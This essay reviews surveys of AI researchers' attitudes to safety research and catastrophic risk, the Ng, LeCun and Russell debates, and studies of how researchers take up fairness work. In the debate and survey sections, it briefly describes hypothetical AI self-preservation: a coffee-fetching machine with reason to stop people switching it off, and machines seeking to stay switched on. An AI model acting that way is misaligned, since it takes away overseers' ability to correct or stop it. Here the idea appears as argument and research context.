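AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the wider field since 2016. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists samples of 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. About half of respondents in 2016 thought society should give AI safety research more priority, and 70 percent did in 2023. The question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable, and its examples included interpretability and policy research. TIME's article *Katja Grace* says researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, but 30 percent of the 2023 respondents did not say it should get more priority.

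*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports similar support in a survey of 524 authors from the top machine learning conferences, about 17 percent of those invited. A strong majority wanted safety research prioritized. They also wanted machine learning institutions to review research for possible harm before publication. Such a review would be more demanding than the statement some NeurIPS authors complained about.

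In 2022 Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for their own views and for guesses about their colleagues' views, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Respondents expected 47 percent of the community to believe that larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Although that question wasn't about safety, the gap shows that researchers can badly misjudge opinion in their own field, so a reviewer who assumes that colleagues dismiss safety may be wrong.

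Two more recent studies reached very different conclusions about catastrophic risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and asked them to agree or disagree with nine statements. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 researchers with AI papers on arXiv and let them describe their main worry in their own words.

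| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Should society give safety research more priority? | 70% said more |
| NLP survey, 2022 | 480 | About 5% | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| Field | 111 | 10% | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
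| Field | 111 | 10% | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3 percent of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

These results are compatible, since a researcher may think that technical people should be concerned about catastrophe, that the danger is overstated, and that fake news is a bigger worry. If everyone in Field's survey answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, because 77 and 43 add up to 120. In the same survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues,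 summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, also found mixed feelings, with 41 percent seeing both high risks and high benefits.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 percent figure as a corrective to public debate about extinction. The figure depends partly on how they sorted the answers, because they counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. Adding these would bring the total to as much as 8.4 percent. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent. Bias and privacy, two central subjects of AI ethics, got only 4.5 and 4.0 percent. Respondents were naming their greatest worry, so a low percentage doesn't show that they consider a subject illegitimate.

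Critics object that AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, as if expertise in AI made people good at forecasting. The answers vary a great deal with the wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

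Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This position goes well beyond wanting more safety research. The result is not directly comparable with the 2024 worries, because a person can favor a slowdown to protect jobs or elections.

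### Who answers, and how candidly

Most people who receive these surveys ignore them, and those who reply may care more about the subject. If researchers who want more safety research were twice as likely to answer as those who don't, a survey would find 70 percent support in a field where only 54 percent support it. Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts paid its 2023 participants $50, which may have attracted some people without strong views. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and acknowledged that their respondents had probably selected themselves.

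Politeness is a separate problem, because it is easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned" about catastrophe and disagreeing may feel callous. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question reduces this pressure because it doesn't suggest an answer.

Some people say that researchers hide their fears instead. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many prominent researchers signed in 2023, aimed to help people voice concerns that were difficult to raise. Both sources want the danger taken more seriously, and researchers have much less reason to be cautious in an anonymous survey. Someone who works among safety researchers may find it just as awkward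 to admit that they are not worried.

Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety, and concluded that AI safety needs clearer explanations of its basic concepts. But people who think a danger is remote have less reason to read about it, so the lack of concern could have come first. The test also favored insiders. One of its four safety terms was "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea about what humanity would want if it knew more, and 77 percent of respondents knew little or nothing about it. Some of them could have spent years making language models refuse dangerous requests without needing the term. The study also gives a doubtful figure for awareness of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of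 it, but the study's own table implies that 37 percent knew at least a little about it.

### Ng, LeCun and the replies

Well-known skeptics have had more influence on public debate than any survey. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that it was too early to work on the danger, not that it was impossible. Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. They disagreed about how long the preparations would take as well as how soon the machines would arrive. Even a distant danger can justify starting now if a method for controlling such machines takes decades to develop.

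By 2023 Ng was arguing instead that large technology companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction to get regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. The companies could have that motive even if the risk is as large as they say.

Yann LeCun's objection, which does not depend on timing, is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argues that people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers will choose machines' goals. In a 2019 Facebook debate, Russell answered that a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that nobody able to build such a machine would be stupid enough to give it that goal without safeguards.

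LeCun still treats safety as an important part of engineering. He expects the people building a system to design its safeguards and check that they work, much as engineers made jet engines reliable by refining them. This is close to Russell's view that a bridge that falls down is a failed bridge. The two disagree about whether ordinary development will produce the safeguards or whether researchers need to work on them separately and in advance. Researchers can help settle this by testing whether systems resist being switched off when nobody intended them to resist.

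LeCun had not changed his mind by 2025, when Field described him as putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, had become more worried in 2023. Hinton said he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement is evidence of growing alarm among safety researchers rather than among skeptics, since he has worked on this problem for years.

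### Approving of safety research without doing it

Researchers can believe that somebody should do safety work without intending to do it themselves. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, after reading Russell's argument about machines with badly chosen goals, 70 percent of respondents said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

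O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar division over responsibility. Two-thirds of their respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects. But when respondents described what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use, mostly by other people. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey from UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so many may also have taken "people who create AI systems" to mean companies.

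For *"That's important, but..."* (2023), Kimberly Do, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from various specialties about the unintended consequences of their research. Most considered it important to think about consequences but rarely did so, because they had no established procedure for it and academic life rewarded quick progress and publications. A researcher can sincerely intend to consider misuse after a deadline, then face another deadline. Interviews are a good way to learn such reasons, though people may prefer to blame the system rather than admit to a lack of interest.

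Recorded behavior also lags behind stated support. In 2023, 70 percent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but such research made up only 1.5 percent of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Respondents can consistently want society to fund safety research that other people do, and the share later rose. Two-thirds support for creators' responsibility is harder to reconcile with what authors did when they had a choice. Only a third of NeurIPS papers discussed societal impact in 2021, and Nishi and colleagues found that most resubmitted ICLR papers kept the methods or procedures that had drawn an ethics flag. These figures cover different people, so they can't show that any individual acted against a stated belief.

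### The work of making fairness acceptable

Researchers who did take on an ethical subject themselves had to fit it into a laboratory's routine work. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022 for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024). All ten worked on fairness to some degree, and most belonged to the same EU-funded project as the interviewers.

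Researchers who started working on fairness early remembered a field focused mainly on making algorithms faster and able to handle more data. One had searched the internet for "fair analytics" and found job fairs for analysts. Another described "a relatively tough period" of convincing colleagues that fairness was a research problem at all. Their early papers later became standard references, one with more than 4,000 citations. These accounts come from people who succeeded, so they leave out anyone who gave up on the subject.

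Fahimi and colleagues borrow the idea of a "doable" problem from Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer research. A problem is doable when the experiment, the laboratory and the outside world fit together, and researchers spend much of their time on the planning and negotiation that make them fit. A fairness formula needs a dataset and a computer, while a study of how a bank's customers experience its credit scores also needs the bank's cooperation, willing customers, skilled interviewers and a long enough grant. One researcher said that projects typically ended before any real user had tried the software. Another had students do short ethnographic studies at partner organizations, but the main results still had to be computer science.

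Several researchers said companies became interested in fairness because they expected regulation. One of them worked with an insurance company that wanted to be ready for new rules, and perhaps to influence them, though it did not necessarily think its models were unfair. This supports the explanation that policy demand raised the subject's standing. But acceptance had limits. One bank dropped plans for a fuller set of credit models because they would have cost too much to build and maintain.

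Researchers also had to get ethics accepted in sciences that were only beginning to adopt AI. Lukacz's *Developing AI for Weather Prediction* uses public documents and recordings of meetings to study an American institute for trustworthy AI in weather and climate research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the institute in 2020, with $20 million in funding over five years. The NSF had called for research on trustworthy AI without specifying a field. Amy McGovern, a computer scientist at the University of Oklahoma, and her collaborators in meteorology were already planning an institute, and they shaped their proposal to fit the call. They then wrote a code of ethics, and McGovern designed a course on AI ethics.

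Forecasters had their own reasons to care about trust. They had worried for decades that computer models would replace their judgment, and they disliked predictions that nobody could explain. Explainable models addressed both that worry and one of the NSF's requirements.

When McGovern helped plan a summer school on AI for predicting the Earth's systems, a colleague argued against including ethics. McGovern recalled that the colleague had nothing against ethics but didn't think their predictions would be biased. At an institute meeting, the researcher Imme Ebert-Uphoff gave two reasons to expect bias. Air-pollution sensors are more common in rich areas, and weather data often underrepresent the Southern Hemisphere. Someone else recalled a model trained only on cyclones from the Northern Hemisphere, although southern ones spin the other way. A forecaster with no training in ethics would recognize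 that as a mistake, so the example was useful for persuading people who thought ethics had nothing to do with their work.
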